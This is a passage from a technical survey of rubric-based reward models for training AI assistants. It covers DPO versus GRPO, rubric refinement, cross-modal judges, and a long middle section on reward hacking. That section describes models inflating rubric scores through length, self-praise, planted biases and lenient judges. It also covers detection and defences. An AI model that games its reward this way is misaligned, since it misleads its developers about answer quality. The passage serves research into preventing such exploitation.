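| Iterative DPO | 80.8 | 35.4 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| GRPO | 81.0 | 34.8 | 56.2 | 44.8 |

GRPO beat ordinary DPO by 9.1 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 2.3 after correcting for length. Its length-corrected lead over iterative DPO was 0.8 points, and iterative DPO scored slightly higher on IFBench, another test of instruction following. Much of GRPO's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from longer answers and from training on the assistant's latest output, which iterative DPO also does.

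Rubric-ARM's reward for GRPO comes from comparisons with a reference answer, so the judge doesn't have to use a numerical scale consistently. This fits Anugraha and colleagues' explanation, although the two studies also differ in their assistants and data. For a developer with a pairwise judge and limited hardware, iterative DPO looks like the safer first choice. GRPO becomes more attractive if the judge's scores are consistent enough to separate answers of nearly equal quality.

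### Separating excellent answers from good ones

As the assistant improves, more of its answers meet every criterion in a simple rubric, and the reward can no longer tell them apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best answers do the most damage. Their argument starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, for which the ideal result is

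π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting assistant, π is the trained one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exponential makes high-scoring answers much more likely, so a mistake about which answers deserve a high score has a large effect.

Suppose we rank answers by their true quality from 0 to 1, and the starting assistant is equally likely to write an answer of any rank. Let the reward be the rank that the reward model assigns, and let β be 0.2. If the reward model ranks every answer correctly, the trained assistant's answer beats a random answer from the original assistant 81% of the time. This falls to 79% if the reward model reverses the order of the worse half of answers, and to 63% if it reverses the better half instead. The assistant moves equally far from its starting point in all three cases.

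Zhang and colleagues refine rubrics using strong answers so that the rubrics can distinguish between such answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the query, then reads two strong answers and adds or sharpens criteria based on how they differ. The iterative version scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and uses the top two as the next pair. For one medical query, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

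Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with GRPO, using weighted sums from each kind of rubric as rewards. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied set from several strong models. The first two columns show results for the medical assistant, and the last two show how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of stronger and weaker answers.

| Rubric | Win rate (%) | HealthBench (%) | Stronger pairs (%) | Weaker pairs (%) |
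|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the query only | 21.7 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Refined on four great, varied pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the base model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the comparisons, so that a mismatch between two models' preferences couldn't confuse the results. Because one model did both, the HealthBench column, which is based on criteria from physicians, is better evidence of real improvement. HealthBench scores rise by 5.1 points from the first row to the last.

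Accuracy on stronger pairs is below 50% partly because ties count as errors. Great pairs improved this accuracy more than good pairs did, as the theory predicts. The last row fits the theory less well, since varied pairs produced the best assistant but not the highest accuracy on stronger pairs.

Some of the benefit may come from knowledge that Gemini's answers brought into the rubrics. When Zhang and colleagues trained the assistant to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers directly, it reached a win rate of 25.8% and a HealthBench score of 30.0%. Training with the best rubrics did clearly better, so they seem to offer more than a way of copying the stronger model. Rubrics written from the query alone did not beat imitation on win rate.

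### Changing the rubric as the assistant learns

Zhang and colleagues finish the rubrics before training the assistant. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) instead revises them between stages of GRPO, using the mistakes the assistant still makes.

Fan and Yoon began with a fault in ordinary judges that they call "vacuous credit". In one example, a patient who had received a stent asked how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the assistant to ask where the patient lived. The judge marked this criterion as met, although the answer only said that guidelines differ between regions.

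To measure how often graders give credit for criteria that answers don't meet, researchers had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion, removing everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%.

Such errors can change which answers GRPO reinforces. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.3 of the first answer's reward is vacuous. That answer is above the group's average of 0.55, so training makes it more likely. Without the vacuous 0.3, its reward would be 0.4, below the new average of 0.475, and training would make it less likely.

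For each criterion, MetaRubric's judge separately scores whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the necessary content and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. For example, an answer that states the wrong sample size contains the necessary content but fails the requirement.

After each stage, the system groups similar criteria and measures how often the assistant fails each group. A criterion's weight is

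w = ω · exp(τ),

where ω is a base weight that reflects its importance. The adjustment τ starts at zero and changes by η · (L − L̄), where L is the group's error rate, L̄ is the average error rate and η is the step size. With a step size of 0.5 and two groups that fail 60% and 20% of the time, the first group's weight rises by about 11% and the second's falls by about 10%. Limits on τ prevent a minor criterion that the assistant often misses from outweighing an essential one.

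Changing a criterion's weight doesn't clarify vague wording, so a language model also proposes clearer criteria. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon accept a revision only if it preserves the original requirement and makes the judge agree more closely with reference judgements on held-out cases. Without these checks, the rubric could gradually come to reward whatever the assistant already does.

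They report gains over GRPO with a fixed judge of 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, and 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard. These gains can't be attributed to rubric revision alone, because the full method also trains on altered versions of each query, in which one important fact changes, and rewards answers from which a small separate model can recover the relevant facts. The tests cover only medicine, where criteria often name a specific fact or action. It may be harder to check whether an answer meets a criterion about tone or originality.

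### Use by AI developers

Most of these experiments trained assistants with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Companies also appear to use written criteria when they train larger models or commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 as an example of rubric rewards improving a model's ability to act as an agent. They describe its method as self-critique, in which the model weighs criteria against its internal priorities.

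Shan and Shao give two more examples. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, from 2024, applies a fixed set of principles to every query. Step-Audio-R1.5, an audio model, combines criteria about sound with a preference reward model and GRPO.

These brief descriptions give little information about the weights, the accuracy of the judges or how the models would have performed without rubrics. Secondhand accounts can also contain errors. For example, Shan and Shao's table lists PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, as the training method for Rubric-ARM, but Xu and colleagues used GRPO. The developers' own report is therefore a better starting point for copying an industrial system, and the place to look for a comparison with the same training without rubrics.

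## How trained models exploit rubrics and scorers

Training makes any behaviour that earns reward more common, whether or not it improves the answers. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Three faults make this possible:

- **The rubric omits a criterion.** Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks.
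- **The judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet.** Suppose the rubric for the savings query requires a question about the interest rate and another about the number of deposits. An answer asks only about the rate, and the judge marks the whole criterion as met.
- **The scorer rewards length or style.** A summary might get a higher number after someone adds a closing paragraph that repeats it.

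These faults need different fixes. A more accurate judge would detect the missing question about deposits but would still give full marks to the answer about Paris, because the rubric doesn't mention the continent.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised against a learned reward model and measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as optimisation continued. Experiments in 2026 found the same rise and fall with written rubrics, even though their explicit criteria might seem harder to exploit.

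### When the rubric score and quality part

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science queries, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the Qwen3 models' answers on a separate benchmark. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it is too expensive to grade every training answer.

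Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores for the 8-billion-parameter medical assistant both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science queries, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Over the last 200 steps of that run, the assistant averaged 94.8% of the available reward on its training rubrics.

Claude can make mistakes too, but a constant error wouldn't make its curve fall while the other rose. If Claude were always five points too strict, its whole curve would be five points lower. The comparison could be misleading only if Claude's errors changed as the assistant's writing changed.

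In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated judging errors from flaws in the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from the judging.

The exploitation rate, measured every 25 steps, is the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected, with each criterion weighted by importance.

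| Training judge | Medical queries | Science queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member thought the answer met. The judge had seemed tolerable beforehand, agreeing with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. Overall agreement is a poor guide to a judge's reliability in training because GRPO reinforces answers that gain credit, even when the judge gives it by mistake.

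HealthBench scores for the medical assistants showed a similar difference. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper reports a loss of 25% of the earlier gain, but its table of scores implies 19%. With the stronger judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion, as in the savings example. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related topic or concept instead of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria and asking for explicit statements should therefore help with either judge, although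 the study didn't test this.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The stronger judge did not prevent the assistant from exploiting gaps in the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of queries when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

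| Quality | Original model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged longer answers, because 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding a fault. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might add.

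As answers met more criteria, they contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the share that were incorrect hardly changed. The assistant seems to have made more errors mainly because it said more. These are correlations, and the study did not retrain the assistant with a better balanced rubric.

The judging prompt may also have exaggerated the preference for the original model. It required judges to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of answer the training had encouraged.

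*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that even a complete rubric can fail if its weighted sum lets easier criteria make up for a serious fault. This happened with answer C in the previous section. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. If "asks for the interest rate" and "avoids a figure based on a guessed rate" form such a group, C's reward falls from 0.69 to 0.34 and A's stays at 0.66. The drawback is that an answer meeting one of the two criteria gets no more credit than an answer meeting neither.

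### Experiments with a known bias

In ordinary training, a judge may have several biases at once, and nobody knows when the assistant begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · b.

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medicine). Because they tracked the ordinary score separately, they could see when the bonus began to drive the reward.

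The assistant exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which this became clear and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
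| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the assistant exploited features with a higher odds ratio sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when good answers often contain a feature, training reinforces it along with whatever makes those answers good. This could make length especially risky, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user needs. But the study didn't include length, and six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

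Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the assistant's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. A general benchmark could fail to reveal this damage. On Arena-Hard, the assistant trained on VerInstruct scored higher with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5).

### Why scoring revisions carries an extra risk

A scorer that overrates long answers can inflate Dual RM's meta-rewards and change which criterion ranks first. Suppose the scorer adds 0.5 points for every 100 extra words. A revision that asks for missing information improves the answer by 1.5 points and adds 20 words, so its measured quality shift is 1.6. A revision for "thoroughness" adds 400 words of repetition and no real improvement, but its measured shift is 2.0, so the system would rank thoroughness first.

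With a fixed judge, this is a measurement error. Training can make it worse, because GRPO reinforces criteria and critiques that lead to longer or smoother text. The judge also writes the revisions, so training may change how it revises. Its revisions could eventually depend little on the named criterion and mostly on what scores well.

This danger is inferred from how Dual RM works and is not a measured result. The trained judge improved greatly on Chat Hard, where the better answers tend to be shorter, which is some reason to doubt a strong drift towards length. However, that benchmark tests the judge's verdicts, and a judge could choose short answers while writing long revisions.

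Developers could test for the problem as follows:

1. For each criterion, have the judge write the usual revision and a control revision of the same length. The control should polish the original without addressing the criterion.
2. Score both revisions and subtract the control's quality shift from the usual one. In the example, "thoroughness" would fall from 2.0 to zero, and asking for missing information would keep its gain of 1.5.
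3. Have people or an independent scorer compare a sample of the revisions without seeing the criteria.
4. Repeat the test during training, and check whether the top criteria increasingly lead to revisions that only the training scorer prefers.

The control revisions might accidentally address the criterion, so someone needs to read a sample of them. If the ranking of criteria changes a lot after the subtraction, the original meta-rewards mostly reflected the scorer's bias toward certain writing styles.

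### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues try to find a rubric's gaps before an assistant does. Their system, RubricArmor, attacks and repairs each rubric:

1. A model writes an answer that should fail the task but meet every criterion.
2. A judge checks whether the answer gets full marks. If it does, a separate quality check confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
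4. The system accepts the revision if the flawed answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria remain intact.
5. The process repeats for at most seven rounds, or stops after three in a row without an accepted revision.

Across nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics led to the right choice 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly from the query and 74.0% for those refined by the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Having the model write a deliberately flawed answer improved accuracy, which was only 71.7% when the model described possible faults without writing an answer and 72.8% when it wrote an answer without deliberate faults. On one benchmark, the repairs increased the average number of criteria only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.66.

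The repaired rubrics also produced better assistants. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 28.9 to 33.6, compared with 31.9 for the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics. Without the correction, the *Chasing the Tail* assistant was slightly ahead, 40.0 to 39.6, so RubricArmor's advantage didn't come from longer answers.

These results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because they compare finished assistants and don't track the reward against an independent measure of quality during training. Training was also short, at about 47 updates (three passes over 2,000 queries in batches of 128), whereas the earliest exploitation in the planted-bias experiments appeared at step 68. Steps aren't directly comparable between studies, but a longer run would be a harder test.

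RubricArmor can repair only the faults that its attacker finds. The same language model serves as attacker, quality checker, repairer and reviewer, so it may miss the same faults in each role. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken quality check can lead to a bad repair.

### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives the assistant a stable target. In EvoRubrics, Ding and colleagues instead train the assistant and the rubric generator together. At each step, the assistant writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

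The system rewards the generator for rubrics that separate the answers, cover different topics, resemble a reference rubric and lead to useful revisions. It measures separation by the standard deviation of the answers' scores, so this part of the reward is 0 if four answers all score 1, and 0.5 if two score 1 and two score 0. The comparison with a reference rubric matters because a trivial criterion, such as whether an answer begins with a greeting, could also separate answers.

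*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) takes another approach, in which a language model compares the current assistant's answers with reference answers and adds criteria based on the differences. Ding and colleagues included it in their tests. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns show the share of available rubric points earned on medical queries, and the last shows how often answers met all the constraints in FollowBench, a test of instruction following.

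| Training | HealthBench Hard (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Supervised | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Online elicitation | 8.0 | 38.7 | 23.7 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

All the reinforcement learning runs started from the supervised model. Training with fixed rubrics raised its score on HealthBench, which also supplied the training data, but lowered its scores on the other two benchmarks. EvoRubrics raised all three scores. Without reference rubrics, EvoRubrics kept most of the HealthBench gain but scored well below the untrained model on the other two benchmarks. A changing rubric therefore still needs some independent standard.

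Online elicitation did much better with Qwen3-8B, scoring 37.7% on HealthBench Hard, compared with 38.3% for fixed rubrics and 42.3% for EvoRubrics. Its collapse with the smaller model may have been an unlucky run, since Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing method. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers both in training and on the rubric-based tests, so we can't tell from these scores whether the assistant learned to exploit that judge.

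*Rubric Dropout* varies the target more simply, by leaving out random criteria. At each step, all answers to a query are scored on the same random subset of its criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8B science assistant's average Claude score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. The medical score rose from 28.2% to 30.1%.

Random dropping works less well on duplicate criteria. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the Claude score further. But dropout only slowed the decline. The science score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with half of it. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric never contained.

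### Making criteria easier to check

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritises criteria that a program can check and combines these checks with a model's judgement of the rest. A program can count five bullet points correctly however confident the prose sounds. The method gives the judge model only the information it needs for each remaining criterion, which leaves fewer shortcuts to exploit. It preserves differences between criterion scores when combining them, and handles serious violations, such as repetitive text or the wrong language, separately.

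This leaves less room for judging errors, but it doesn't settle whether the criteria are the right ones, since a response can have the required five bullet points and still be useless. Prioritizing checkable criteria could also shift attention away from qualities a program can't measure, such as tone or originality. To check for these problems, developers would need to have people rate the resulting assistant, without the rubric, against one trained on the same criteria with an ordinary judge.

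### Warning signs during training

The clearest sign that a model is exploiting its rubric is a rubric score that keeps rising while an independent judge's score levels off or falls. The independent judge should come from a different model family, and it should make some of its assessments without the rubric, because even a stronger judge would miss the same faults if it used the same incomplete rubric. Using the stronger judge on a separate set of queries every 20 or 25 steps takes far less compute than using it on every training answer.

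Developers can also have a stronger judge recheck criteria that the training judge has newly marked as met. If the stronger judge rejects a growing share of them, the assistant is probably exploiting the training judge. Reading the answers in question would show whether the criterion needs clearer wording.

Answer length is worth watching, but it is an unreliable sign of exploitation by itself. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, answers nearly tripled in length. But in an experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), answers became 33% shorter while the rubric score on held-out queries rose from 0.756 to 0.795. It also helps to look for repeated openings, self-praise, standard disclaimers and other features that spread across unrelated queries.

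Another sign requires no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the assistant write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable those same answers were without it. The self-internalisation gap is the average of

log p(token | query) − log p(token | query and rubric).

A gap of −0.5 means that a typical token is about 0.61 times as probable without the rubric. As the assistant learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. In four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the gap then levelled off or widened again while the training score kept rising. Each setting had only one training run, so developers should confirm this signal with an independent judge.

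Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that compares early and late answers in training logs. It detected the exploitation in all six affected runs and placed the start of the exploitation an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The test didn't include the two unaffected runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

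When the training and independent scores diverge, developers can return to the checkpoint with the best independent score. In the science run with the full rubric, this would have kept a checkpoint that Claude scored at 67.5% instead of one it scored at about 46%.

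## Applying a text-trained judge to images, video and audio

Developers who train image generators or assistants that describe videos also need reward models. Most preference data covers text and images, and much less covers video and audio. If a judge trained only on text could rate images, developers could reuse their existing labels.

Liang and colleagues report "robust cross-modal transfer" for Dual RM, but the effect in their figures is much smaller when we compare the trained judge with the untrained model and exclude text questions. In another experiment, text-only training helped a scorer on some visual tasks and harmed it on others. There is stronger evidence that a rubric from one model can help a different model judge images, although some of those rubrics may simply reveal the answer.

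### Omni-RewardBench

Liang and colleagues used Omni-RewardBench, a benchmark that Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) created in *Omni-Reward*. It has 3,725 preference pairs in nine tasks. Each pair comes with a human-written criterion, and the judge must decide which answer is better by that criterion.

| Task | What the judge compares | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text answers to a text query | 417 |
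| Image understanding | Text answers about an image | 528 |
| Video understanding | Text answers about a video | 443 |
| Audio understanding | Text answers about a recording | 357 |
| Image generation | Images made from a description | 509 |
| Video generation | Videos made from a description | 529 |
| Audio generation | Recordings made from a description | 411 |
| 3D generation | Objects, shown from several angles | 302 |
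| Image editing | Edited versions of an image | 229 |

In one image-editing example, the criterion was that a cup of beer should clearly replace the coffee, with recognisable foam and colour. The annotators preferred image B. GPT-4o found recognisable beer in both images but chose A because B contained several glasses and had changed a cupcake. Those are reasonable complaints about an edit, but neither was part of the criterion.

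Three doctoral students in computer science who co-wrote the paper also wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. They could choose either answer or declare a tie. Under the guidelines, they were to examine both answers before writing criteria, whereas the RubricBench annotators wrote theirs without seeing the answers. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed about the preference. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Discarding the disagreements probably removed many close calls, so judges may do better on this benchmark than they would on unfiltered pairs.

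The annotators wrote an average of 7.6 criteria per pair of answers for image generation and 2.0 for image editing. The benchmark seems to count each criterion as a separate pair, so the 509 image-generation pairs probably involve far fewer distinct pairs of images. This makes the results less certain than the totals suggest.

Models are less accurate at applying a criterion when it conflicts with the choice they make without it. Jin and colleagues first had models choose between answers without a criterion, then split the pairs by whether that choice matched the annotators' label. When the models judged the pairs again with the criterion, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 26.3 points lower on the pairs where its first choice differed from the label than on the pairs where it matched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.5 points lower. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a model can get the matching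 pairs right by ignoring the criterion.

### Dual RM's gain on visual tasks

For this test, Liang and colleagues trained the Dual RM judge only on text. They gave it reference criteria during GRPO instead of having it write its own, and gave it the benchmark's human criteria at test time. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge can apply a given criterion to an image or video, but not whether it can identify which criterion matters, which is the purpose of Dual RM's planning and selection stages.

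Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 72.18% before this training. Supervised training lowered its score to 70.06%, and GRPO then raised it to 74.51%, a net gain of 2.33 points. The paper describes an average improvement of about four points, but that is measured from the score after supervised training.

| Task | Untrained (%) | Supervised (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.95 | 78.51 | 83.88 | +7.93 |
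| Image understanding | 70.00 | 66.11 | 70.46 | +0.46 |
| Video understanding | 77.77 | 76.05 | 76.57 | −1.20 |
| Image generation | 66.80 | 67.73 | 70.68 | +3.88 |
| Video generation | 74.72 | 74.62 | 77.41 | +2.69 |
| Image editing | 67.81 | 57.35 | 68.11 | +0.30 |
| Average of all six | 72.18 | 70.06 | 74.51 | +2.33 |
| Average without text | 71.42 | 68.37 | 72.65 | +1.23 |

One of the six subsets is text, the modality the judge was trained on, although the paper calls all six unseen. Text accounts for more than half of the total gain. The average score on the other five subsets rose by only 1.23 points, and the score on video understanding fell slightly. The improvement in image editing is about one more correct verdict.

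The drop after supervised training also came mostly from one task. The score on image editing fell by more than ten points, while the scores on image and video generation hardly changed. A developer who stopped after that stage would have a judge that was better at text but much worse at edited images. Liang and colleagues don't report DPO on this benchmark, so we can't tell whether it would have reversed the drop as GRPO did.

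It is also unclear which text the judge was trained on. The paper mentions only "the Omni dataset", which could mean the separate training set that Jin and colleagues released or the text part of the benchmark. If it was the benchmark, the judge would have been trained on the text questions used to test it, and the rise to 83.88% would not be a fair measure, though the visual results would still be valid.

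Qwen3-VL-8B could already read images and video before it was trained on text as a judge. From that training it could have learned to compare two answers by a criterion, a skill it might then apply to images. The gains in image and video generation fit this explanation. The lack of improvement in image and video understanding doesn't, because answers in those tasks are text and therefore closer to the training data.

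The trained judge is the only part of Dual RM that carries over to images. Qwen3-VL-8B outputs text, so it can't revise a generated picture. The Skywork scorer can't rate one either, because it accepts only text. To use quality shifts on images, developers would need an image-editing model and a visual scorer. They would also have to check that the editor changed only what the criterion asked for, which the beer example suggests is difficult.

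Liang and colleagues did not test the judge on audio or 3D objects.

### Text-only training of a scorer

Jin and colleagues tested transfer on all nine tasks with a scorer instead of a judge. They started from MiniCPM-o-2.6, a model that accepts text, images, video and audio. They froze the parts that process images and sound and trained the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss. One version was trained only on about 74,000 text pairs, and another only on about 82,000 image-generation and video-generation pairs.

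They measured accuracy with and without tied pairs. Dual RM's results exclude ties, so the comparable figures are in the right-hand columns.

| Task | Untrained, ties (%) | Text only, ties (%) | Untrained, no ties (%) | Text only, no ties (%) | Generation only, no ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 61.4 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 85.3 | 59.8 |
| Image understanding | 51.9 | 54.7 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 55.4 |
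| Video understanding | 61.0 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 76.8 | 59.7 |
| Audio understanding | 60.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 63.5 |
| Image generation | 47.4 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 67.8 |
| Video generation | 39.7 | 43.9 | 61.2 | 49.8 | 73.6 |
| Audio generation | 21.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| 3D generation | 37.1 | 49.7 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 77.3 |
| Image editing | 39.3 | 54.2 | 48.8 | 59.9 | 65.7 |

Text-only training appears to transfer well only when ties are included. It raises the average of the eight other tasks by about 10 points with ties, but by only 1.0 without them.

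The method for detecting ties probably explains most of this difference. The untrained model acts as a judge and has to declare a tie itself. The trained version is a scorer, and its two scores count as a tie when they differ by less than a threshold. Jin and colleagues tried different thresholds and reported the highest accuracy, which gave the scorer an advantage the judge didn't have. Audio generation gained 34 points with ties included but only 3 without them, so most of that improvement has little to do with recognising the better recording.

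Without ties, text-only training improved accuracy when the answers being judged were text, even if the question concerned a video or recording, but reduced it to about the level of guessing on generated images and videos. Training on generated images and videos raised accuracy on all five generation and editing tasks and lowered it on all four tasks with text answers. Text accuracy fell from 74.0% to 59.8%.

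Image editing is an exception, with a gain of 11 points from text-only training. It also improved in every other version that Jin and colleagues trained, whatever the data, so the cause may be the change from judge to scorer. The untrained model was slightly below chance on this task, so it had plenty of room to improve.

The change of format also makes the rest of the table harder to interpret. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues had judges either compare two answers directly or score them one at a time. Averaged over the results with and without ties, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 71.6% by comparing and 53.3% by scoring. An 18-point difference between formats could easily hide a small transfer effect or be mistaken for one. The contrast between text-only and generation-only training is more reliable, because both of those versions score answers one at a time.

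These results seem to conflict with Dual RM's. Text training raised the Dual RM judge's accuracy by 3.9 points on generated images and 2.7 on generated videos, but lowered the scorer's by 7.0 and 11.4. This may be because a judge still describes images in words, which it could do before training, while a scorer has to learn from scratch to turn an image into a score. A scorer trained without images has no examples of which images deserve a high score. Neither study tested this explanation, and the base models also differed greatly in how well they judged images before this training.

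### Transfer to audio

The clearest transfer in Jin and colleagues' results is to audio. Their full training set has 317,000 pairs covering text, image understanding, image generation and video generation, but no audio. Excluding ties, the scorer trained on this set reached 75.5% on audio understanding, up from 69.8%, and 66.4% on audio generation, up from 54.8%. GPT-4o's audio version scored 53.3% on audio generation. Scores on 3D generation also rose, from 54.9% to 77.7%, but this is less surprising because the model receives 3D objects as images.

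Several kinds of training data contributed to the gain in audio generation. Training on text alone brought accuracy to 58.1%, generated images and videos raised it to 58.8%, and image-understanding data raised it to 63.6%. A developer without audio labels might therefore do better training on a mixture of other data than on text alone.

Training on explicit criteria improved accuracy on some tasks. GPT-4o wrote criteria for about 69,000 of the training pairs, and three other models checked that each criterion agreed with the pair's label. Without those pairs, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 62.3% on text and from 75.5% to 59.3% on audio understanding, where it was lower than the untrained model's. Accuracy on audio generation hardly changed. At least for text answers, much of the transfer seems to come from practice in following a stated criterion.

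Jin and colleagues also measured how closely models' scores on different tasks correlate. Correlations among text, image and video understanding are between 0.8 and 0.9, and those among image, video and 3D generation are mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. The tasks fall into the same two groups as in the training experiment, which makes the division more convincing. But these correlations don't show that training on one task improves another, because a larger model may be better at everything.

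### Compared with training on visual data

Jin and colleagues trained two reward models on their data. Omni-RewardModel-BT is the scorer trained on the full set. Omni-RewardModel-R1 is a judge that writes a critique before giving its verdict, and it was trained with GRPO on 10,000 of the pairs. The table shows average accuracy without ties, before and after training, on the five visual tasks that Liang and colleagues tested.

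| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
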